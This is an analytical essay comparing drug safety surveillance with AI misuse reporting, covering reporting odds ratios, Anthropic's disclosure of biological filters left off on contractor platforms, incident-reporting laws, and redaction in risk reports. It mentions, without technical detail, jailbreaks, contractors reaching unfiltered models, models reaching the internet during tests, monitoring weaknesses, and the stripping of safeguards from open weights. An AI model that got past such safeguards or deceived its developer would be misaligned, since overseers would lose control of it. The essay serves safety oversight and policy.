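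The FDA receives about two million reports a year, too many for its staff to start by reading them all, so software first looks for events that turn up unusually often in reports about one drug. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio, which compares four counts. The numbers here are invented.

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other events |
|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | a = 20 | b = 980 |
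| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 199,000 |

reporting odds ratio = (a/b)/(c/d) = (20/980)/(1,000/199,000) ≈ 4.1

The 95% confidence interval is about 2.6 to 6.4. Since the whole interval is above 1, liver failure makes up a larger share of the reports about this drug than chance would easily explain. This pattern is a safety signal, which means it suggests a new or larger risk that needs study but doesn't prove that the risk exists. Reviewers would then read the 20 reports to see whether the illness began after the first dose, whether it improved when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether another drug or disease could explain it.

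The ratio is calculated only from reports, so a ratio of 4 does not mean that the drug quadruples the risk of liver failure. The ratio also depends on what else people report. If the same drug had prompted 480 reports of other events instead of 980, the ratio would be about 8, with the same number of cases of liver failure.

### Missing reports and missing users

Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to a regulator. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. This range matters more than the median because it means nobody can estimate the number of reactions simply by scaling up the reports. Sixty reports could represent about 330 reactions or 3,000.

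Publicity also changes the share of cases that people report. Jordan, Logan and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*, describe how French reports of rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, more than doubled after a warning drew attention to it in 2001. In the invented example, doubling the liver reports would raise the ratio from 4 to 8 even though the drug had not changed.

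Publicity can also affect what people blame for a side effect. Jordan and colleagues cite 81 patients with a rare form of bone death in the jaw. Reports attributed it solely to bisphosphonates, bone drugs already known for this effect, although the patients had also had chemotherapy, steroids or both.

A database of adverse event reports doesn't include the number of people who took a drug without trouble. A hundred reports might be alarming for a drug with 5,000 users and unremarkable for one with five million. In August 2025, the FDA began publishing new reports daily instead of quarterly. Outsiders can now spot a pattern sooner, but they still can't tell from the database how many people were at risk. Faster publication may also mean that more unconfirmed patterns reach the news.

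### How Sentinel supplies the denominator

The FDA built its Sentinel system to fill this gap. Insurers and health systems keep their own records but convert them to a common format. The agency sends them all the same program, and each runs it on its own data and returns the totals. The records show who received a drug, for how long, and who became ill, so the FDA can calculate a rate. Its estimate of about 30 cases of the eye condition NAION per 100,000 person-years on GLP-1 drugs came from Sentinel.

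Knowing how many people take a drug, and for how long, can reverse the impression left by counting reports. After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received far more reports of serious bleeding for dabigatran than for warfarin, the older drug. But doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding and seldom reported it. *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013) used Sentinel's pilot version to compare the rates. Among people with an irregular heartbeat, it found 1.6 stomach or bowel bleeds per 100,000 days on dabigatran and 3.5 on warfarin.

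This comparison did not adjust for differences between the patients. Graham, Reichman and colleagues (2015) later matched about 134,000 older patients more carefully. Major stomach and bowel bleeding was 28% more common on dabigatran, while bleeding inside the skull was 66% less common. The first reports had exaggerated the bleeding problem, and the first correction somewhat understated it.

Publicity can affect health records too. Jordan and colleagues found that monthly mental health contacts among adults rose from 8.32% to 8.93% after warnings about mood and behavior for the class of asthma drugs that includes montelukast. They attribute the rise to greater awareness among patients and prescribers.

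### Cases of misuse without a rate

AI developers have something like case reports, but they find and select most of the cases themselves. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers).

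The biological cases include scientists whom Anthropic blocked. One request was for help making a virus more harmful, according to WDBO (2026), an Orlando radio station. These cases are evidence that some people with relevant training attempt dangerous work with a model, which no test before release could have established. They are much weaker evidence of how much the model helped or whether anyone intended to build a weapon.

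Anthropic could count victims in its cyber cases. It linked one group to Russian espionage and identified more than 20 organizations that the group had targeted. Another group broke into a software supplier and took data from roughly 200 of the supplier's customers. But these counts don't give a rate of misuse. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical. A drug regulator couldn't calculate even a reporting odds ratio from only its most striking case reports.

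Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found none of this misuse on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. It points to the safeguards on these models, which may well have helped. But the models were available for only part of the period, and Mowshowitz describes Fable 5's adoption as relatively low. Without user numbers, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the safeguards. Anthropic may also have missed some cases.

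Broader counts are also hard to interpret. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The figure includes bans under several policies, including the rules on which countries may use Claude. If it rose next year, the cause could be more misuse, more customers or better detection.

Developers have the missing denominator, the total number of conversations, because every conversation passes through their systems. AllMind AI's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* summarizes an Anthropic study of about 1.5 million conversations. The study estimated that roughly 1 in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. This rate measures potential rather than confirmed harm, but Anthropic could publish a similar one for suspected biological misuse. Outsiders could help check that rate.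 Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR studied how people use the model.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's revision of its rating for known chemical and biological weapons is the clearest case of a developer correcting its own assessment. The February 2026 rating relied mainly on the company's safeguards, but Anthropic did not know that one part of its operation lacked them.

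That part was its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test a model's answers so that the company can improve it. The Next Web reports that the biological filters were off there from May 2025 to April 2026, and that about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges in that time. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to a reviewer, which was how the company would have noticed that the filters were off.

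Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, and it used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same systems | 757 | No reading reported |
| Deliberate safety testing | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

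Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That fits its argument in February that someone trying to make a weapon would need help over many weeks.

This is better evidence than a list of notable cases, because Anthropic searched all the traffic instead of waiting for complaints. But by the logic of the rule of three, finding no concerning transcripts in a random sample of 30 is compatible with about 34 among the 378 from safety testing. A larger uncertainty is how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic could estimate this by planting known examples among the transcripts and counting how many Sonnet 5 flags.

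In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised the February rating from "very low" to "low", explaining that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a possible route to misuse. It added that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The change was justified even though the review found no harm, because a risk rating is about what could have happened, and the main argument behind the February rating had been false for 50,000 people.

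Mowshowitz thinks the correction suggests further errors and makes it harder to understand why Anthropic is willing to defend "very low" elsewhere in the report. The correction seems a fair reason to have less confidence in Anthropic's knowledge of its own safeguards, but it has little bearing on the company's separate arguments about what its models would do of their own accord.

The correction probably reached fewer people than it should have. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, calls it a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Most news coverage led with the separate change to the misalignment rating. The summary in OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in an incident database that draws on the news, covers misalignment, cyber incidents and an unreleased model but does not mention the missing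 filters. Counts of AI incidents from such a database therefore depend partly on what journalists found interesting.

Anthropic does not always find its own failures. In April 2026, an outsider told the company that a few contractors had gained access to models beyond their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among its most capable. The contractors had had this access for several weeks, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview without the biological filters. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

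A letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress describes a similar delay after Anthropic's models reached the real internet during tests. The earliest incident went unnoticed for roughly three months, until Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. These were testing accidents rather than misuse by customers, but detecting either depends on noticing that a control has failed.

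Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will check for them. The Next Web found nothing comparable from any rival. Uneven reporting creates a bias much like the one in drug reports. The developer that searches hardest and publishes most can look more dangerous than a rival that has the same gap but has done no review.

### What the law makes developers report

California's SB 53 has required developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will require it from January 2027. The EU's AI Act also requires reporting, and developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to meet that duty.

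| | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Death, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication of reports |
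| California, SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after theft of or tampering with model weights, or after loss of control; or a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | An anonymized yearly summary, from 2027 |
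| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, with definitions largely modeled on California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly report from the office |

The deadlines are short, but few kinds of incident must be reported. SB 53 probably would not have required a report on the contractor gap, because nobody was hurt and no model deceived the company. The EU's incident rule probably would not have required one either, unless a regulator counted the missing filters as a serious cybersecurity breach. New York's legislature passed a broader definition of a reportable incident that included a critical failure of technical controls, which might have covered the gap, but the governor and legislature later agreed to follow California more closely.

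A second route in the EU code fits this case better. A developer that signs the code must update the risk report it gives to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. An eleven-month failure of the main safeguard would seem to qualify. The update would inform the regulator, but not necessarily customers or the public.

Drug companies must report a serious and unexpected event even if they doubt that their drug caused it, so regulators receive many weak reports and look for patterns in them. By contrast, the AI rules mostly require reports only of severe harm or something close to it. Such events should be extremely rare, so regulators will have too few to find a pattern. They would learn more from near misses, such as filters that stopped working, evasions that succeeded, and dangerous requests that a reviewer caught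 late.

### Whether system cards change

Developers do correct system cards. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and had added six entries to the card's change log by the end of the month. In two of them, it clarified its alignment tests and said more plainly that finding no failures in them does not prove the model reliable elsewhere. In another, it corrected scores on a health benchmark that it had set up wrongly. The rest added test results and information about other products. None of the six changed the model's biological or cybersecurity rating.

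OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, published on 17 November, puts its change log first, ahead of the safety overview. That is the right place for it, and drug labels likewise list recent major changes at the top. The log is useful, but its entry on the error in the health scores gives neither the old nor the new values, so a reader can't tell from it whether the error mattered.

Anthropic made a more important correction to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Mythos Preview. Three days after publication, it clarified that testers had tried to defeat only one key part of its monitoring system. A careful reading was enough to reveal, without an incident, that the evidence was narrower than it had seemed.

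Other updates appear in separate documents. OpenAI issued an update for GPT-5.6 in August. In October, it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and, nineteen days later, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which introduces another model. A business customer who wants the current assessment of one model may have to find and combine several documents, whereas a doctor can read one current label for a drug.

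Some provisional statements stay the same long after release. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks edits to company documents, recorded a change in September 2026 to OpenAI's page for GPT-5, a 2025 model, but OpenAI had only rearranged some links. OpenAI still said there that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was treating the model as High out of caution. A year of use had apparently not led OpenAI to make the statement firmer or withdraw it.

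AI models are replaced so quickly that by the time anyone has enough evidence to correct a model's card, most customers may have moved to the next model. But successive models often share filters, monitoring and contractors, so what developers learn about these stays relevant for longer. A correction should therefore appear on the current model's card as well as the old model's.

### The data that would settle the question

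To show that later evidence can correct a first assessment, developers would need to publish three numbers next to their count of confirmed misuse cases. One is the denominator, such as the number of conversations about biology. Another is coverage, the share of those conversations that the monitoring actually reaches. The last is the detection rate, the share of dangerous conversations that the monitoring catches when it does run. A rough estimate of the true number of cases is then

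cases ≈ confirmed cases / (coverage × detection rate).

Suppose a developer monitors 80% of 40 million biology conversations, detects 60% of the misuse in that 80%, and confirms 12 cases. The estimated total is 25 cases, or about 0.6 per million conversations. This assumes that misuse is equally common in the unmonitored conversations, which may be optimistic. Anthropic's feedback platforms had no monitoring coverage for eleven months, so the absence of alerts from them provided no information about misuse there.

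Outside testers could measure the detection rate by secretly sending harmless stand-ins for dangerous requests. If the monitoring caught 120 out of 200, the estimated rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 53% to 67%. The testers should send these requests through every channel, including contractor platforms and accounts with looser filters. A few dozen on the feedback platforms would almost certainly have exposed the missing filters within days.

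Developers should also keep a public record of each risk rating, when they changed it, who found the error, and how long it took to find and announce. The contractor gap took eleven months to find and about four more to announce. One case can't show what is normal. But if several developers kept such records for two years and found most errors themselves within weeks, regulators could reasonably accept provisional first ratings. If developers kept finding errors only after many months, or through outside tips and rivals' disclosures, they would have to allow for undetected failures in their first ratings and keep stronger safeguards until they had checked that these were running everywhere.

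## Where deliberate misuse differs from a drug side effect

A drug's label doesn't change how the drug acts on the body, but people who want to misuse an AI model can read what its developer publishes and change their plans. This is one of several reasons why developers can only partly follow the example of drug labels, and why regulators and outside evaluators should see some evidence that the public does not.

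### Warnings to people who can't avoid the harm

A patient who reads about a side effect can avoid it by not taking the drug. But someone who stops using a model after reading that it could help make a biological weapon is still just as likely to die in an attack, because an attacker can still use it. Warning users therefore does little to protect them from misuse by others. The warning is most useful to those who can limit what others do with the model, such as regulators, who can demand stronger safeguards, and businesses, which can check their own customers.

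Some drugs also harm people who never took them. Overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that spread to others, and US rules require manufacturers to warn doctors on antibiotic labels that unnecessary prescriptions increase this risk. But a doctor can refuse to prescribe an antibiotic, while most people who use an AI model need nobody's permission, so the developer has to rely on filters and account checks to prevent misuse. The public still has a reason to read about the risk, because voters influence how strictly governments regulate AI. To judge how strict those rules should be, voters need information about how well the safeguards work more than instructions for safe use.

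### Readers who want to cause harm

A general score for biological knowledge is of little use to an attacker, but a description of how testers got past the filters could save an attacker weeks of work. Comparisons between models are harder to judge because they could help both businesses and attackers. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. A business could use that result to choose a safer model, and an attacker could use it to choose one that refuses less often. But an attacker could also discover the difference by trying a few models, so hiding it would probably hurt businesses more than attackers.

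Secrecy can also do harm, because a flaw that few people know about may stay unfixed. Suppose a hidden flaw lets 10% of harmful attempts through. Publishing it would raise the rate to 50% until the developer fixes it, and the fix would cut the rate to 5%. If the flaw stays secret and unfixed, the average rate over a year is 10%. If the developer publishes it immediately, the average is 8.75% when the fix takes one month and 12.5% when it takes two. Reporting the flaw privately, fixing it within a month and then publishing it works best, with an average of 5.4%.

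Software companies have long asked researchers to wait until a security flaw is fixed before publishing it. Anthropic did something similar when it disclosed missing filters on its feedback platforms about four months after closing the gap. Waiting works less well for flaws that nobody can fix, and a developer may have to withhold their details for much longer.

### Past rates and rare catastrophes

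If a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 patients this year, it will probably do so at the same rate next year if similar patients take it. Misuse has no such stable rate. Anthropic writes in its safety policy that it expects to keep misuse of its models from making catastrophes significantly more likely, but that it can't guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers". The number of known jailbreaks also depends on who is looking. Mowshowitz concludes from the August Risk Report that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, and he doubts that even the institute comes close to finding all it could.

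Bacteria also adapt to antibiotics, and doctors respond by tracking resistance and changing their advice. AI developers could similarly date each rating and state what would overturn it. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) already asks developers of general-purpose AI to tell regulators what foreseeable conditions would invalidate their case for accepting the risk.

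Averages are also a poor guide when a harm is very rare and very large. A hazard that kills 1,000 people every year and one that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing ten million both kill 1,000 people a year on average. But over ten years, the first would kill 10,000 people, while the second would have a 99.9% chance of killing nobody. Ten years without an attack would rule out only a yearly chance above about 26%, by the same calculation as for ten safeguard tests without a failure. A developer should therefore state the probability and size of a catastrophe separately, and not offer an attack-free record as evidence that the risk is tiny.

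Engineers estimate the risk of a nuclear accident from the failure rates of individual parts. In its August estimate for novel weapons, Anthropic similarly multiplied the chances of an attempt, a success and a use. But engineers can test a valve thousands of times, while nobody can measure how often a well-funded group will try to build a weapon.

### Who approves the tests and thresholds

Drug companies run their own trials and draft their own labels, much as AI developers run their own tests and write their own system cards. But a drug company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a drug, while AI developers mostly set their own thresholds and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed them.

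Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company could have scored 54% by adopting the best practice already in use for each criterion. None scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores reflect companies' written commitments, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse than its score.

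Many companies promised only to act "as appropriate" or to "consider" a pause, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether they have kept their word. California's SB 53 may encourage such vagueness, because a developer can be liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, and vague promises are harder to violate.

When no regulator has approved a disclosure, readers need information that drug labels can leave out, such as why the developer chose a test and who could have overruled its conclusion. Stelling and colleagues also want developers to log and justify changes to their policies, because outsiders otherwise can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker promise. Anthropic keeps a change log, but in the May 2026 entry it explains the new novel-weapons threshold only as a way "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). A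 reader would have to compare the two versions of the policy to see that the threshold had risen.

### Models that change after release

A company that changes a drug's formula has to go back to the FDA. AI developers can update a model at any time by training it further or giving it new tools. Under the EU code, if a deliberate change seriously undermines a developer's case for accepting the risk, the developer must finish a new assessment and update its report before putting the changed model on the market. The code also generally requires developers to update the reports for their most capable models every six months.

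This works only while the developer controls the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and share the altered copy under a new name. The developer can't filter the copy's answers, see how people use it or recall it. In the formula for residual misuse risk, s, the chance of getting past the safeguards, rises to nearly 1 for the copy, so a card that is accurate about the original model may be badly wrong about the copy.

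Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Almost all had a model card, but only 75% of the models had any safety-specific fields and 21% had a policy on acceptable use. Popular models were no better documented than the rest. Even these figures overstate how much safety information the cards provide, because many safety sections contain only a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" and don't describe any test. Cards also seldom disclose which other models shaped a model's behavior, for instance by generating its training data.

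Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would list a model's ancestors, the source of its safety training and how well its safeguards hold up under attack. The card would help businesses that build on open models in good faith, but it would do little about people who remove safeguards on purpose, since they have no reason to fill it in honestly. Developers of open-weight models should therefore test them with the safeguards removed and further training added, and base the risk rating on the results. The EU code's duty to protect the weights against theft ends once the developer publishes them, so a bad test result can change little after the decision to publish.

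### Full evidence for regulators, a redacted version for the public

Layered disclosure lets outsiders check a developer's evidence without giving it to attackers. The developer gives regulators and outside evaluators the full evidence, including how testers got past the safeguards. The public gets a version with the dangerous details removed. Drug labels also have layers, but any patient may read the most detailed one. The three main laws and codes divide the evidence between readers differently.

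| | What the developer must write | Who reads it | What the developer may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A Model Report with the case for accepting the risk, all relevant test results, and the safeguards and their limits | The EU's AI Office, by the time the model goes on the market; the public gets a summary where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk | From the AI Office, only what national security law requires; from the public, details that would weaken safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
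| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model; large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk | The public, by the time of release | Trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, with a description of what is missing and why |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety documents largely modeled on California's | The public and the state's new AI office | Much the same as in California |

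The EU's approach comes closest to layered disclosure. The Model Report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can read the answers as well as the scores. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators, within the limits of confidentiality. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it submits an interim version that explains why it is going ahead with the release. Millions of people could start using the model in that time, before any official has seen the complete evidence.

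California gives the public more information than the EU does, but it gives officials less. The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years, but no official automatically reads it. If a developer hides a weak argument behind a redaction, the state may find out only if it investigates. In the EU, the public depends on the AI Office to notice problems and act on them. The Office has been able to enforce the rules only since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

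Without a right to the full evidence, even legislators depend on what a company is willing to tell them. In a follow-up letter about Anthropic's testing accidents, Rep. Casar's office lists questions that the company had not fully answered. These included which models and tests its review of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three known incidents were the only ones.

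### Outside evaluators with inside access

Some outside evaluators now work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports, the arrangement METR had hoped for in May. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

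The EU code helps officials judge the value of such a review. A developer must tell the AI Office what access and resources it gave outside evaluators and why it chose those evaluators. If it used none, it must justify that decision.

Inside access can reveal problems that no published document would. Mowshowitz describes how a METR employee tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those the company already knew about. The public version should leave out the details of these weaknesses, at least until Anthropic has fixed them. The public could still learn how many there were, how serious they were and whether they have been fixed.

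### What redaction protects and what it can hide

Supporters of redaction argue that it prevents misuse and lets companies write more candidly, because staff might leave the worst problems out of internal reports if every report had to be safe for attackers to read. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk* praises how Anthropic handled its 2025 report on sabotage. The company marked which conclusions relied on redacted evidence and showed that evidence to METR. METR checked that the redactions were justified and interviewed an employee to verify many of the company's claims. The public therefore knew that someone outside the company had seen the redacted evidence.

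Critics worry that redaction can also hide a weak argument. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic redacted one of the seven routes by which an attacker might get around its safeguards against known weapons. If each of the seven had a 1% chance of working, at least one would work about 7% of the time. If the hidden route's chance were 20% instead, the figure would be about 25%. A reader of the public version can't tell these cases apart, but the hidden route may be the one that an attacker should not read about. Anthropic also redacted an entire appendix of the report, including its title.

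Companies redact for commercial reasons too. Anthropic's policy allows redactions for public safety, legal duties, privacy and intellectual property, among other grounds. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, so some could object if the public version misled readers. An outside reviewer is a stronger check. In a full review, the reviewer sees nearly everything and publishes an opinion on whether the redactions are reasonable and whether they affect any disagreement with the company.

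Anthropic's policy still requires such a review only for significantly redacted reports on models that could dramatically speed up AI research. The company's leaders, its board or the trust decide whether the redactions are significant. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review, but it had not requested one for the August report when Anthropic published it.

A company can withhold evidence without redacting anything. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR notes that Anthropic did not ask it to comment on any specific redactions, but that the February report relied heavily on evidence that was never public, such as internal test suites. METR needed answers to more than two dozen questions to judge the report. A report with no redactions can therefore be harder to check than one with many. Companies should mark every conclusion that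 depends on unpublished evidence, whether they cut the evidence from the report or never included it.

The August 2026 report contains an unusual objection to a redaction. Anthropic gave a Claude model, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. According to The Next Web, the model took 24 minutes to produce a review that called the section it examined candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms. One concerned a fully redacted incident that the model rated among the most informative about alignment, meaning how reliably Anthropic's models act as their developers intend. The model wrote that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and argued that Anthropic could have published a less detailed account.

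Anthropic published the review, called the criticisms fair and left the redaction in place. The model's praise is weak evidence, since Anthropic trained the model and chose what it would review. Its objection is stronger evidence because it went against the company's decision, although a 24-minute review by an AI model can't replace an independent evaluator. Anthropic may have had a good reason that the model's review didn't account for. Mowshowitz was "a bit worried" that the hidden incident might be worse than the ones Anthropic disclosed. A short public description, with an outside evaluator's opinion on whether the rest should stay secret, would have eased much of that worry.

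### How to test whether the layers work

A layered system has to let the public reach roughly the same conclusion as people who read the full report. Researchers could test this by asking 20 outside specialists to estimate the model's risk after reading the public version, and again after reading the full version. If about as many lowered their estimates as raised them, the redactions probably did not make the model look safer than it was. If 15 or more raised their estimates, the public version would be misleading. If rises and falls were equally likely, that many specialists would raise their estimates only about 2% of the time.

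The system also has to keep useful details from attackers, and a second experiment could test whether it does. Vetted testers would try to get past a model's safeguards using harmless stand-ins for dangerous requests. One group would have no documents, another would have the public version, and a third would have the full version. If the group with the public version succeeded faster than the group with no documents, the developer would have published too much. If the group with the full version was no faster than the others, the redactions would have protected nothing, and the developer would need another reason to keep them.

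Developers could also publish a yearly count of their redactions, with the reason for each, how many an outside reviewer disputed and how many the developer has since lifted. Redactions that protect an unfixed flaw should be lifted once the flaw is fixed. If most of them are still in place a year later, regulators should ask whether the flaws are still unfixed or the developer is hiding something else.

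## One finding written for regulators, business users and the public

In an invented example, a developer is about to release a model called Alder. The developer gives 40 beginners a harmless laboratory task that needs some of the same skills as making a biological weapon. Twenty, picked at random, may use Alder with its safeguards off, and the other 20 have only the internet. Seven succeed with Alder and four without it. With the safeguards on, testers then make 600 independent attempts to get past them, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous requests, and all 600 fail.

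### What the numbers show

The success rate is 35% with Alder and 20% without it. The relative gain is 75%, because 35/20 = 1.75, and the absolute gain is 15 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval for the absolute gain is

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65/20 + 0.20 × 0.80/20) = 0.15 ± 0.27,

or from 12 points worse to 42 points better. If Alder made no difference and the same 11 people were going to succeed anyway, at least seven of them would land in the Alder group about 24% of the time. The developer would need about 185 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 35%.

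Even a much larger trial can be inconclusive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested 153 novices and pooled the results from all its tasks. It estimated that a language model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. It got more information by also recording how far people progressed, and those with a model did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Alder's developer could also record how far its 40 beginners progress.

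The choice of stand-in task also affects the result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but they worked on computers rather than at a laboratory bench. A developer might therefore get a far more alarming figure for the same model by choosing a different task.

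The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/600, or 0.5%, on the safeguards' failure rate for attempts like those tested. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked before trusting a count of zero. Suppose the testers had tried 20 wordings of each of 30 methods, and all the wordings of a method worked or failed together. The 600 attempts would then count as only about 30 independent attempts, and the upper bound would be about 10%.

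None of this gives a probability of real harm, because nobody knows how many people will try to misuse Alder or how skilled they will be. Suppose the 15-point gain carried over exactly to a real weapon and 0.5% of attempts got past the safeguards. Ten attempts a year would then cause about one extra success every 130 years, and 1,000 attempts a year would cause three every four years. If skilled attackers made the ten attempts and got past the safeguards every time, they would cause three extra successes every two years. The true gain could also be zero, in which case Alder would cause no extra successes.

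### Two headlines from the same results

A journalist could write "AI makes beginners 75% more likely to succeed at bioweapon-related task". The arithmetic is correct, but the headline leaves out that the 75% increase is a difference of three people, that chance could explain it, that the task was harmless and that the safeguards were off.

Another could write "AI safeguards stop all 600 attacks, and trial finds no significant help for beginners", which is also true. But a reader wouldn't learn that the trial is compatible with a gain of 42 points, or that someone who made 200 tries could have as much as a 63% chance of getting through, at 0.5% per try.

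Reporting the success rates in both groups would prevent much of the first misunderstanding. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a real BBC news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some readers were told that eating mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%, and others that it lowered the risk from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. Readers given only the 50% figure were typically off by 11 and 6 percentage points when they estimated the two rates. Those given the rates typically remembered them exactly, and found the story just as interesting and easy to follow. Readers of the Alder headline would probably make even larger errors, since few people have any idea how often beginners complete a laboratory task.

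Journalists often take their figures from the company. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the maker of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab announced that the drug slowed decline by 27%. The difference was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, but the press release omitted the scale's length, and news coverage repeated the company's framing. Alder's developer should therefore put "7 of 20, compared with 4 of 20" in its own announcement.

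### The entry for a regulator

| Alder and biological weapons | Entry of 1 February 2027 |
|---|---|
| Severity | One successful attack could kill thousands of people. |
| Size of effect | With safeguards off, 7 of 20 beginners completed a harmless stand-in task, compared with 4 of 20 without Alder. The difference is 15 percentage points (95% interval: 12 points worse to 42 points better). |
| Strength of evidence | Weak, because the trial was small and used a stand-in. It does not settle whether Alder helps, so do not treat it as evidence of safety. |
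| Safeguards | None of 600 independent attempts got through. For attempts like these, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.5% per attempt. Repeated or more skilled attempts may do better. The confidential annex describes the methods. |
| Unknown | The number and skill of attackers. These results give no probability of an attack. |
| What to do | Require the safeguards to stay on. Ask for a trial with about 185 people per group, and for proof that the filters run on every channel. |
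| Next review | 3 May 2027, or as soon as anyone confirms a safeguard failure. |

Severity has its own line because a very rare catastrophe and a frequent small harm can have the same average harm. The effect appears as two success rates and a range because readers understand numbers better than words. In the studies covered by *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, individual readers' interpretations of "rare" ranged from 0 to 80%.

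The strength of the evidence needs a separate line because readers tend to assume the evidence is good. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about eye protection against COVID-19. People who saw no rating of the evidence responded much like those told its quality was high. Those told it was low trusted the information less and thought eye protection less effective.

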